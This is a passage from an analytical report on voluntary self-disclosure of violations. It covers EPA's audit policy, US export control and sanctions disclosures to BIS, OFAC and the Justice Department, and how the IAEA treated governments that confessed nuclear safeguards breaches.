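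Even if Stafford's estimates are correct, few companies were in a position to abuse the reward. Only about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities disclosed a violation in 2001. Nearly 90 percent had not been inspected in the previous five years, so most had little to gain from a break from inspections.

### Do companies look harder?

Nobody knows how many audits companies carry out, because companies do not have to tell EPA about them. A company might audit its plant, fix every violation it finds and report none of them. The environment would benefit just as much, but the audit would not appear in EPA's figures. The number of disclosures could therefore understate what the policy has achieved.

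Toffel and Short looked for indirect evidence in the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. A company that audits itself properly should notice a corroded tank or an untrained operator before an accident happens. Among facilities that had to report such releases, the expected number at those that disclosed violations fell by 20 percent afterward, relative to similar facilities that had not disclosed, or by about 0.35 releases a year from an earlier average of 1.7.

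The improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23 percent. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was only 7 percent and could have been due to chance. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short also found that facilities that disclosed violations had better compliance records afterwards.

This is the best evidence that the policy does more than collect overdue forms, because toxic releases harm people whether or not the company disclosed a serious violation. It doesn't prove that disclosure caused the improvement, because a company that hires a better environmental manager may start both disclosing violations and preventing accidents. Matching facilities on their past records can't rule this out. The data also show how many releases occurred but not how harmful they were.

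Facilities with poor records didn't improve. A company that has neglected its equipment for years may file a disclosure without gaining the skill or motivation to run a good audit.

### Online disclosure

In December 2015, EPA moved most disclosures to an automated website called eDisclosure, which sorts violations into two categories. Category 1 covers right-to-know violations that meet all nine conditions. The company automatically receives a notice that it owes no penalty, provided that its report is accurate and complete, and EPA checks only a sample of these reports. For Category 2, which covers everything else, the company receives only an acknowledgement. If EPA later considers enforcement action, it then decides whether the company qualifies for a discount.

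This saves staff time, but companies that report missing paperwork get the quickest and surest answer. A company that admits to illegal emissions may wait years without knowing whether it will pay a fine. Companies weigh that uncertainty when they decide whether to confess, as cartel members did under the European Commission's first leniency program.

EPA also said it would screen Category 2 reports for crimes and imminent hazards. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure*, published in June 2022, concluded that the agency could not be sure this screening worked. EPA might therefore have missed reports of dangerous violations. According to Kirkland's summary, EPA had no written national guidance or training on screening, most regional offices screened inconsistently or not at all, and some staff didn't know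 whose job it was. JD Supra's *Agency Watchdog* adds that the website was not designed to flag serious concerns.

The inspector general also criticized EPA for not measuring what the policy achieved. The agency accepted all the recommendations and planned to carry out most of them by September 2023.

EPA's disclosure website does not seem to have made disclosure much more common. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone?* reports that EPA received an average of just over 540 online disclosures a year from 2016. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) records 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities. In 2001, companies disclosed violations at 1,158 facilities, about one in every thousand that the agency regulated.

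### A friendlier agency

The Audit Policy has not changed since 2000, but EPA has changed how it enforces the law. Its December 2025 memo, *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, tells staff to make timely compliance their main aim in inspections, investigations and enforcement. The memo came without an audit privilege or new penalty rules, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026). Companies therefore have the same formal incentives to disclose as before.

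Sources disagree about whether the threat of enforcement behind those incentives has weakened. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counts 16 civil lawsuits against polluters in 2025, compared with 67 in 2021, 86 in 2017 and 127 in 2013. EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, an annotated version of the agency's announcement, reports that the number of hazardous waste inspections in the first ten months of the new administration was the second lowest in 20 years.

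EPA points instead to the 2,127 civil cases it concluded in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. Former officials credit the previous administration for that total, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*. The fiscal year began in October 2024, and cases often take a long time to conclude, so the number of new lawsuits is probably a better guide to the risk polluters now face.

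D'Angelo and Green, who advise companies on environmental law, expect companies to disclose more under a less aggressive agency. They say many companies were more willing to look for and report their own violations under earlier administrations that took a similar approach. This could well be true of companies that want to comply and mainly fear an unpredictable regulator. But the research on inspections suggests that less enforcement will also give companies less reason to come forward, especially about violations that saved them a lot of money.

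The two lawyers also tell clients to be "strategic about which potential noncompliance issues to disclose" and which simply to correct from now on. This is sensible legal advice and a good reason not to expect companies to report their worst violations to EPA. The 538 reports in fiscal 2025 came in before the December memo, so they don't show whether the friendlier approach will bring in more disclosures or fewer.

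## What do companies gain by disclosing export control and sanctions violations?

Environmental disclosures have mostly concerned missing paperwork, and American export control officials also receive many reports of minor errors. Since 2022 these officials have tried to resolve minor reports quickly and to get more reports of serious violations, partly by threatening companies that find a serious violation and choose not to report it.

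Three US authorities enforce export controls and sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which are commercial products that also have military uses. These include advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organizations that can't receive specified goods without a license. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies and countries. The Justice Department prosecutes willful violations.

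If a company knowingly sells controlled chips to a sanctioned buyer, BIS and OFAC can each seek a civil penalty for the same shipment, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A company that confesses to one of them therefore has to consider what the others will do.

### One sale under the sanctions rules

OFAC starts from a base penalty and adjusts it to the facts. The base depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether OFAC considers the case egregious, for example because managers knew they were breaking the law. In an ordinary case, the base is half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed, and a fixed amount from a schedule if it did not. In an egregious case, the base is half the legal maximum if the company disclosed, and the full maximum if it did not. Under most sanctions programs, the maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the value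 of the transaction and a fixed sum ($377,700 in 2025).

Suppose a company sells laboratory equipment worth $80,000 to a sanctioned customer. The schedule sets the penalty for a transaction of that size at $100,000.

| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 |

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the company would disclose an ordinary violation only if it thought the chance of detection was at least 40 percent, and an egregious one only if it thought the chance was at least 50 percent. Probably few companies think OFAC is that likely to detect a single sale. But OFAC can also go below the base penalty or close a case without any penalty, and more companies probably disclose for that reason than because of the penalty table.

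Britain has offered less in the worst cases. Its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation long reduced penalties by up to 50 percent for disclosing a "serious" breach but only up to 30 percent for the "most serious" ones. In July 2025 it proposed a single maximum of 30 percent for both. With a 30 percent discount and no other benefit, disclosure would lower a company's expected penalty only if the company thought its chance of being caught otherwise was above 70 percent.

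### A fast track for minor violations

A September 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided disclosures into two tracks. A violation is "minor or technical" if it involves no aggravating factor, such as willfulness or harm to national security. Examples include immaterial errors in export filings, records lost in a flood, and use of the wrong license exception when another would have covered the shipment. A company can email a short report of these violations and combine a quarter's worth in one submission. Within 60 days, BIS generally either says it will take no action or sends a warning letter. Companies on this track don't have to review their past five years of exports unless BIS asks them to (Baker McKenzie, 2024).

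Companies that report paperwork violations also get the fastest answers from EPA's disclosure website, but BIS had a particular reason to save time on such cases. It had only about 150 enforcement agents for the whole country in January 2024, according to a speech by Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Announces Self-Disclosure Updates*.

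A company that finds a significant violation should notify BIS as soon as possible. It then has 180 days to investigate and send a full account. If it meets the deadline, BIS treats the entire disclosure as made on the day of the first notice, even for violations the company discovered later. The notice therefore works somewhat like an antitrust marker, although it protects the company against BIS learning of the violation from another source rather than against a rival applying first.

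After investigating, BIS can close the case, send a warning letter, seek a penalty or refer the matter to the Justice Department. It can also choose a non-monetary penalty for violations that are too serious for a warning but did no serious harm to national security. BIS then issues an order barring the company from exporting, but suspends it on conditions such as better staff training.

Disclosure also helps a company deal with items that have already been exported illegally. A company that knows about an illegal export generally can't sell, move, store or service the item without BIS's permission. For example, a manufacturer that learns one of its machines reached a Chinese factory without the required license would commit a new violation by continuing to maintain it. Once it has told BIS about the export, it can ask for permission. It can also bring the machine back to the United States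 just by notifying the bureau, though neither step excuses the original export.

### Making silence more expensive

BIS announced in April 2023 that it would treat a firm's deliberate nondisclosure of a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and the 2024 rule added this policy to its regulations. BIS reasons that nondisclosure can add to the harm because the government can't limit the damage from an export it doesn't know about. Besides raising the penalty, nondisclosure can lead BIS to bring charges in a case that would otherwise have ended with a warning letter.

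The rule also removed the caps on base penalties for ordinary violations. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Codifies VSD Policies, Removes Caps on Non-Egregious Base Export Penalties*, Axelrod explains that the base penalty could not exceed $250,000 even if the transaction was worth a billion dollars. The cap was $125,000 if the company disclosed the violation. The base penalty can now be as much as the full value of the transaction, or half that if the company disclosed.

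For a shipment worth $100 million, the highest base penalty rose from $250,000 to $100 million without a disclosure, and from $125,000 to $50 million with one. Companies now have a much stronger reason to avoid violations, but disclosure still halves the highest base penalty. A company that considers only these base penalties will disclose only if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 50 percent, as before.

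How BIS treats silence can change this. Suppose BIS would consider the $100 million case egregious if the company had deliberately hidden it. The base penalty would then be the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipment, or $200 million. If the company could settle for $50 million by disclosing, disclosure would have the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of detection was above 25 percent.

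However, companies can't make this calculation with much confidence, because BIS doesn't specify how much weight it will give to a decision not to disclose. The 2024 rule also removed the percentages that the guidelines had attached to some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25 percent for a first violation. BIS said these figures had led companies to make wrong assumptions about the reductions they would get. The change gave officials more flexibility, but companies are less likely to disclose violations when they can't predict the reduction.

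The threat gives companies another reason not to investigate themselves, because it applies only to a firm that has uncovered a violation. Axelrod answered that companies can't escape by "self-blinding", because BIS also considers the quality of a company's compliance program when it sets a penalty. This helps, but BIS would probably find it harder to show that a company should have investigated than that it investigated and hid the result.

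BIS also encourages companies to report one another. If a company's tip leads to enforcement against someone else, BIS counts it as "exceptional cooperation" in any future case against the company that gave the tip, even an unrelated one. An exporter acting alone therefore has to worry about being reported by other companies, much as a cartel member has to worry about its partners. Competitors may have good reason to report a violation, since they can lose sales to the violator. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the disk drive maker Seagate kept supplying the Chinese company Huawei after its two main rivals had stopped because of a new export rule. BIS fined Seagate $300 million, the largest standalone penalty in the bureau's history. But a competitor can usually offer less evidence than a cartel partner, because it sees only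 its lost sales and doesn't have the incriminating emails.

### Avoiding criminal charges

The Justice Department, unlike BIS, can promise that a company will escape prosecution, and its offer improved in 2026. On March 30, its National Security Division confirmed that the department's new policy on corporate crime applies to export controls and sanctions, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control And Sanctions* (2026).

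Under the division's earlier policy, a company that disclosed a crime, cooperated fully and corrected the wrongdoing could generally expect a non-prosecution agreement and no criminal fine. In such an agreement, prosecutors don't file charges as long as the company keeps certain promises. Under the new policy, such a company can generally expect a declination, which is a decision not to prosecute.

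This presumption does not apply if there are aggravating circumstances, such as pervasive misconduct, significant harm or a recent prior offense. The company can still expect a non-prosecution agreement, usually a short one without an outside monitor. The department has also committed to a fine at least 50 percent below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range.

The change is a modest gain for a company that meets every condition, because the earlier policy already spared it a conviction and a criminal fine. It mainly frees the company from having to accept an agreement that prosecutors could accuse it of breaking. Even before the change, the division could decline to prosecute, as it did for the NASA contractor in 2025.

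The company must disclose to the appropriate part of the Justice Department, so a report to BIS alone may not be enough. A company that has just found an illegal shipment must therefore decide early whether to tell prosecutors, when it may not yet know whether an employee broke the law on purpose. Telling them may turn a civil matter into a criminal one, but if the company tells only BIS and BIS refers the case, it may have lost its best chance of a declination.

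An executive who took part in an illegal export scheme would also have a strong reason to oppose disclosing it, even if disclosure might help the company. Antitrust leniency can protect a company's cooperating executives, while the Justice Department's 2026 policy offers its declinations to companies. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of them was a Super Micro co-founder and board member, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

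### Are companies disclosing more?

BIS has cited large increases in serious disclosures. It has also said that the total number of disclosures did not change, but that statement covers a different period.

The fast track for minor violations began as a policy in June 2022. In April 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported no material change in the total number of disclosures since then, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The largest reported increase, 80 percent, covers only disclosures of potentially serious violations. BDO's *BIS Announces Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program* cites Axelrod's January 2024 speech for this figure. BIS's press release *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) gives a smaller one.

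| Date of BIS statement | What BIS counted | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | All disclosures | Before and after June 2022 | No material change |
| January 2024 | Potentially serious violations | Fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023 | +80% |
| September 2024 | Significant violations | 12 months before and after the new policies | Nearly +30% |

The total number of disclosures can hold steady even if serious cases rise sharply. A BIS official put the total at about 200 a year in fiscal 2009, according to FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*. If BIS still received 200 and 20 were serious, an 80 percent rise in serious disclosures would add only 16 reports, or 8 percent of the total. The 20 is hypothetical because BIS gave percentages but not counts. If the true number is small, a few extra cases could also explain why one increase was so much larger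 than the other.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from the threat to penalize companies for not disclosing. Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* describes the 80 percent rise as a comparison of fiscal years, while BDO describes it as an annual increase since April 2023. Fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, so if Volkov's account is right, more than half of that year had passed before BIS announced the threat. It is also unclear when the 12 months in the September 2024 press release began, because BIS announced its new policies in stages from 2022 on and didn't specify in the release which announcement it was counting from.

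Exporters also had more rules to follow. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and in fiscal 2023 it issued 15 rules on Russia, Belarus and Iran. Disclosures of serious violations might well have increased even if BIS had not changed its disclosure policy. The risk of detection was rising too. In fiscal 2023, BIS completed 1,509 end-use checks, in which officials verify foreign buyers and how they use the goods. It had completed 1,151 the year before, according to BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*.

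Axelrod took the increases as evidence that the policies were working. They may have been, but BIS was judging its own program and also decided which disclosures counted as serious. A better test would have a control group, like the one in the study of Spanish and European cartels.

Tips about other companies also rose. BIS reported a 33 percent increase in the January 2024 speech, and in September it reported a nearly 20 percent increase in tips that produced actionable leads. Higher fines alone don't seem to have deterred companies from disclosing. The official quoted by FreightWaves said BIS had seen no drop in disclosures after Congress increased the penalties for export violations.

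### What companies have paid

Most companies that disclose possible violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pay no penalty. Of the disclosures that BIS received and resolved in fiscal 2005, it found no violation in 55 percent and sent a warning letter in 42 percent, according to an archived version of its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that officials have more recently described penalties after a disclosure as unusual. The exceptions tend to involve semiconductors, Russia or companies on the Entity List.

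GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, disclosed that it had sent 74 shipments of semiconductor wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In October 2024, BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000. Two months later, Integra Technologies, which had also disclosed its violation and cooperated, paid $3.3 million for sending transistors and related products worth $6.67 million to Russian users.

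The case of Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, surprised lawyers more. Distributors working with its Shanghai subsidiary had supplied flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to a plant of SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. Exporters can send such parts to most buyers without a license, but they need one for SMIC because it is on the Entity List. The subsidiary allegedly knew who the buyer was but did not realize that deliveries within China needed an American license. Exyte investigated the deliveries and disclosed them. The parts were worth about $2.8 million, and BIS fined Exyte $1.5 million.

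Teledyne FLIR sent eight thermal cameras to an address in Hong Kong that BIS had put on the Entity List for its links to shipments bound for Russia. The company had asked its screening software supplier whether the software checked addresses listed without a company name, and the supplier replied that it was working on the problem. FLIR disclosed the shipments soon after an employee noticed one of them in February 2025. It paid $1 million for 19 violations.

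Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, did not disclose its violations. BIS had sent the company a letter requiring a license for sales to SMIC. The company then built machines partly in the United States and finished them in South Korea before they went to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that BIS rejected an argument borrowed from customs law, under which enough work in another country can change a product's origin. In February 2026, BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, the most the law allowed.

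| Company | Disclosed? | Value of goods | Penalty | Share of legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | Under 2% |
| Integra | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | Under 25% |
| Exyte | Yes | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | Under 30% |
| Teledyne FLIR | Yes | Not given | $1 million | About 14% |
| Applied Materials | No | About $126 million | $252 million | 100% |

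(For GlobalFoundries and Integra, the last column takes the maximum to be twice the value of the goods, which is the lowest it could have been. The value for Applied Materials is half its penalty.)

Disclosure does not explain the whole difference in how BIS treated Applied Materials and the others. Applied Materials had received a specific warning and found a way around it, whereas Exyte had misunderstood a rule and FLIR had relied on faulty software. BIS would probably have treated Exyte and FLIR more gently even if it had discovered their violations itself. Companies that make honest mistakes are also more likely to disclose them, so disclosed violations tend to be milder.

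Published penalties also omit two large groups. The first is companies that disclosed and received only a warning letter, so the table makes disclosure look more expensive than it usually is. The second is companies that kept quiet and were never caught. They paid nothing, and nobody knows how many there are. A manager deciding whether to disclose needs to know the average cost of staying silent, but among companies that stayed silent, the published penalties cover only those that BIS caught.

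The four companies that disclosed also had very different results. BIS fined GlobalFoundries 3 percent of the value of its goods and Exyte about 54 percent. For an ordinary disclosed violation, the base penalty is at most half the value of the goods, or $1.4 million for Exyte. Exyte paid slightly more than that, even though its goods were not very sensitive. BIS may have given more weight to the buyer or to the weakness of Exyte's compliance program. Disclosing may well have saved Exyte money, since the base penalty could otherwise have been $2.8 million, but the company could hardly have predicted how much.

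### A tougher agency

BIS reports $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, up from $10 million in 2024, and says that its enforcement became far stronger that year. But $95 million of the 2025 total came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. Seagate likewise accounted for nearly all of the $303 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2023. Completed civil cases fell from 147 in fiscal 2023 to 53 in fiscal 2025.

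These totals are a poor measure of the risk that an ordinary exporter faces. Very large fines give companies with a lot to hide more reason to disclose, but only if they believe that BIS might find out anyway. The number of end-use checks is a better sign of the risk of detection, and it rose again, to 1,840 in fiscal 2025. BIS also reports a major increase in enforcement staff in 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the bureau had meanwhile lost nearly all of its most experienced senior officials, which may limit what the new staff can do at first.

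In January 2026, the administration also began to consider license applications for some advanced AI chips case by case if exporters met certain conditions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The change could affect disclosures because BIS treats a violation more leniently if it would probably have granted a license. A company that shipped such chips without a license may now have a better argument for a low penalty, though perhaps only for shipments made after the change.

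BIS still encourages companies to disclose violations. But Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the agency penalizes those that do more aggressively, companies may prefer to correct violations internally without reporting them. The firm advises exporters, who want lower fines, but its warning fits the economic theory. Exyte's $1.5 million penalty may deter careless exports, but it also raises the fine that the next company expects if it discloses.

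## How have governments been treated when they confessed to breaking a treaty?

When Exyte disclosed its deliveries to SMIC, it at least knew which agency would set the penalty and the maximum the law allowed. A government that confesses to breaking a treaty answers to other governments, which may include both allies and rivals. They usually decide how to respond only after hearing the confession.

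Nuclear safeguards, the reports and inspections that show whether a country is using its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, provide the most cases. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used reactor fuel can both produce material for a bomb. These countries may do either, but they must tell the IAEA.

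Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* what should happen when a country breaches its nuclear safeguards obligations. Inspectors report the breach to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member governments. If the Board decides that the breach amounts to "non-compliance", it must tell the country to fix the problem and must report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the IAEA's statute doesn't define non-compliance or set a deadline for reporting it, so the Board has plenty of room to be lenient.

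### Romania, Libya and South Korea

In April 1992, Romania told the IAEA that its former regime had carried out secret nuclear research, and asked for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed that an experiment in December 1985 had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992). Making a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's Board took note of the non-compliance, was satisfied that Romania had corrected it, and thanked the government for raising the matter. It also sent the case to the Security Council, as the IAEA's statute required, but only "for information purposes".

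The confession did Romania's new leaders very little harm, because they were reporting an offence by the regime they had replaced. Their position was much like that of a company that discloses violations at a factory it has just bought.

Libya had more to lose. On December 19, 2003, the same government that had run its secret weapons programs announced that it would give them up. It had broken its safeguards agreement over many years and acquired documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. In a March 2004 resolution, the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but commended it for the steps it was taking to remedy this and again reported the case "for information purposes only". UN Secretary-General Annan (2004) passed the resolution on to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*, and the Council welcomed Libya's decision in April.

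Goldschmidt (2007) writes in *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* that secret diplomacy convinced Libya's leaders that the country would be safer and richer without these weapons. Rewards soon followed. The United States stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya in April 2004 and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Libya in 2007, and Libya took a seat on the Security Council in January 2008. Libya plainly got much more than immunity, though its nuclear confession can't have earned all of this, since the terrorism listing presumably depended on other conduct too.

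The announcement covered all of Libya's weapons of mass destruction, so it also involved the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya's Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* records that the Council's statement cited Libya's active cooperation with both agencies. The response to Libya is weak evidence of how governments would treat a confession under the chemical weapons treaty alone, because they were responding to a single deal that covered all of its weapons programs.

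South Korea's confession was less spontaneous than the other two. On August 23, 2004, the government told the IAEA it had discovered in June that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They made only 200 milligrams but enriched some of it to 77 percent, while a typical power reactor needs about 3 percent. The government submitted the report with the first declaration it owed under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access and that had taken effect in February.

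Inspectors were also getting close. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) recounts how South Korea refused to let them visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea allowed a visit in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still insisted that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

South Korea was even slower to admit its plutonium work. In 1997, inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a reactor site in Seoul. They raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged no plutonium work. Later samples confirmed the finding, the IAEA asked for an explanation in December 2003, and the following March the government admitted that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment in the early 1980s. Some of the country's work on converting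 uranium into metal was revealed only by the inspections that followed the August declaration. American prosecutors would probably not have accepted much of this as voluntary self-disclosure, because South Korea had a duty to report and the IAEA already held some of the evidence.

The Board was nevertheless more lenient with South Korea than with Romania. In a conclusion published that November (IAEA, 2004), it called the failure to report "of serious concern". But it noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council. In its review for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful use.

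### Iran's partial confession

Iran was already under investigation when it made a deal with the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in October 2003. It promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. In return, the ministers indicated that they would not seek to refer it to the Security Council at the next IAEA Board meeting. This was close to a leniency agreement, since Iran would disclose everything and escape the penalty.

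The next month, the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its obligations. The Board honored the bargain and made no finding of non-compliance. But in March 2004, ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had not disclosed its work on a more advanced type of centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. He called this "a setback to Iran's stated policy of transparency", according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

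The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, after Iran had broken a promise to stop converting uranium for enrichment. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and in December the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Goldschmidt argues in *Safeguards Noncompliance* that by then it was too late to stop Iran from ignoring the order.

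A promise of leniency is hard to use as leverage if the party that made it cannot quickly withdraw it. The European Commission could withdraw Deltafina's conditional immunity in the tobacco cartel case and fine the company when it broke the terms. The governments on the IAEA's Board, however, needed a majority for each step against Iran, and they were still hoping to negotiate.

| Country | What it admitted | What prompted the admission | What the IAEA Board decided | What the Security Council did |
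|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Separating plutonium in 1985 | A new government discovered the old regime's work | Non-compliance, with thanks | Received the case for information |
| Libya, 2003 | A secret nuclear weapons program | Secret diplomacy | Non-compliance, with praise | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | A new duty to declare, and inspectors' questions | "Serious concern" but no finding | Received no report |
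| Iran, 2003 | Part of a program it had long concealed | An IAEA investigation | No finding until 2005 | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006 |

### How much did confessing matter?

The table suggests that governments do well if they confess, but the four countries differed in other ways, and some critics think the Board simply favored its friends. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) points out that the IAEA reported on South Korea and Iran in the same week of November 2004 and that both had hidden similar work. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8.

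South Korea had advantages unrelated to its honesty. It was an American ally and was taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear program. Goldschmidt notes that reporting it to the Security Council would have been embarrassing, especially when the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran for much more severe violations. South Korean officials also campaigned hard to persuade other governments that scientists had done the experiments without permission. The Board accepted this, although according to the Arms Control Association, South Korea had run a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s and given it up under American pressure.

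The other obvious explanation is how serious the conduct was. In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, compares seven cases using factors such as whether the country intended to produce bomb material on a larger scale. Carlson found such an intention in Iran but not in South Korea. Iran's program also had possible weapons-related elements, and Iran had obstructed inspectors, all of which matters more than a few kilograms of uranium.

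The seriousness of the breach doesn't explain Libya's treatment, though. Libya more or less admitted that it had been trying to build a nuclear weapon, which Iran denied, and Libya was no ally of the governments that rewarded it. The main difference was that Libya then gave inspectors unrestricted access and let American and British experts help dismantle its equipment. In Carlson's comparison, Iraq, North Korea and Iran obstructed safeguards, while Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt did not. (He seems to have overlooked South Korea's earlier refusals, or to have counted only what it did after the breaches came to light.) The Security Council didn't penalize any of the four that cooperated.

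Egypt is the most awkward of these cases for anyone who wants governments to confess. In 2004, the IAEA found published documents suggesting that Egypt had nuclear material and facilities it had never reported. Inspectors then learned that it had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, among other things, and had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003. Egypt said it had been unsure what it had to report. The Board made no finding of non-compliance, did not report Egypt to the Security Council, and did not ask for the inspectors' report to be made public, though it had asked for this in South Korea's case.

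Egypt had not come forward on its own, but the Board treated it as well as South Korea and arguably better than Romania. The Board appears to reward cooperation no matter when it begins, so a government can keep a violation secret and cooperate only if inspectors discover it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that confessing would do a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and extra inspections. If it stays silent, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding the violation. A government that is caught can still cooperate and suffer about the same harm, so staying silent does it an average of 2 units of harm. It would have reason to confess only if being caught did more than 50 units of harm, even to a government that cooperated afterwards.

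The penalty for refusing to cooperate may also be small. The IAEA first reported North Korea to the Security Council in the 1990s, but the Council took no measures against the country's weapons program until North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Goldschmidt blames divisions among the five permanent members, any of which can veto a resolution, and especially China's veto threats. A government with an ally among the five may expect little punishment even if inspectors catch it, in which case leniency is worth little to it.

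Too few governments have confessed to breaking a treaty for anyone to tell how much their treatment depended on the confession, on how friendly they were with other governments, or on how serious the breach was. As with exporters, nobody knows how many governments kept quiet about a breach and were never caught.

### Proposals to make the response predictable

Goldschmidt has proposed ways to make the consequences of a breach depend less on which government committed it. The later versions would give cooperative governments some assurance, though none of his proposals is an amnesty.

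His 2007 proposal was the harshest. The Security Council would pass a binding resolution in advance, requiring any state the IAEA reported for non-compliance to suspend enrichment and similar activities for a set period. Inspectors could also ask the Council for wider powers in that state. A government that confessed would have faced the same suspension as one that inspectors caught.

In 2009 he limited the suspension to states that did not "fully and proactively cooperate". He also wanted the Board to treat almost every special report on a country as a report of non-compliance, and to tell the Security Council about cooperative countries for information only, as it had with Libya. He proposed applying this retrospectively to South Korea and Egypt. Every serious breach would then go on record, and the government's later conduct would affect only the consequences. Governments could rely on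 a fixed practice more easily than on one where the Board sometimes denies that a breach has occurred.

The last version spelled out the consequences in stages:

1. If a state in non-compliance did not cooperate adequately, the Security Council would give inspectors extra access at the IAEA's request.
2. If the director general could not report within 60 days that the state was granting this access in full, the Council would order it to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing.
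3. If it still refused, the Council would call on other countries to halt military cooperation with it, including sales of equipment.

This would deal with part of the North Korean problem, because obstruction would have worse consequences. It would do less about the Egyptian problem, because a government could avoid all three stages by cooperating after inspectors had found the violation, so it would still have little reason to report first. To change that, the Board would have to give better treatment to a government that came forward on its own than to one that cooperated only after it was caught.

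The veto is another weakness of the plan. Goldschmidt tells the five permanent members that they would keep their veto over resolutions about particular countries. This might make them more willing to agree, but a government allied with one of them could still expect to escape consequences.

Others prefer to leave the Board its discretion. Carlson considers Goldschmidt's approach too rigid and worries that it would send cases that don't threaten peace to the Security Council. He would give the Board guidelines instead, as Australia proposed in 2004. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former ambassador to the IAEA, argues that even a definition of non-compliance would be risky, since governments might use it to avoid reporting a dangerous case that its drafters had not foreseen. He wants the Board to follow its own precedents. Discretion also lets governments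 give a country the benefit of the doubt or leave time for diplomacy.

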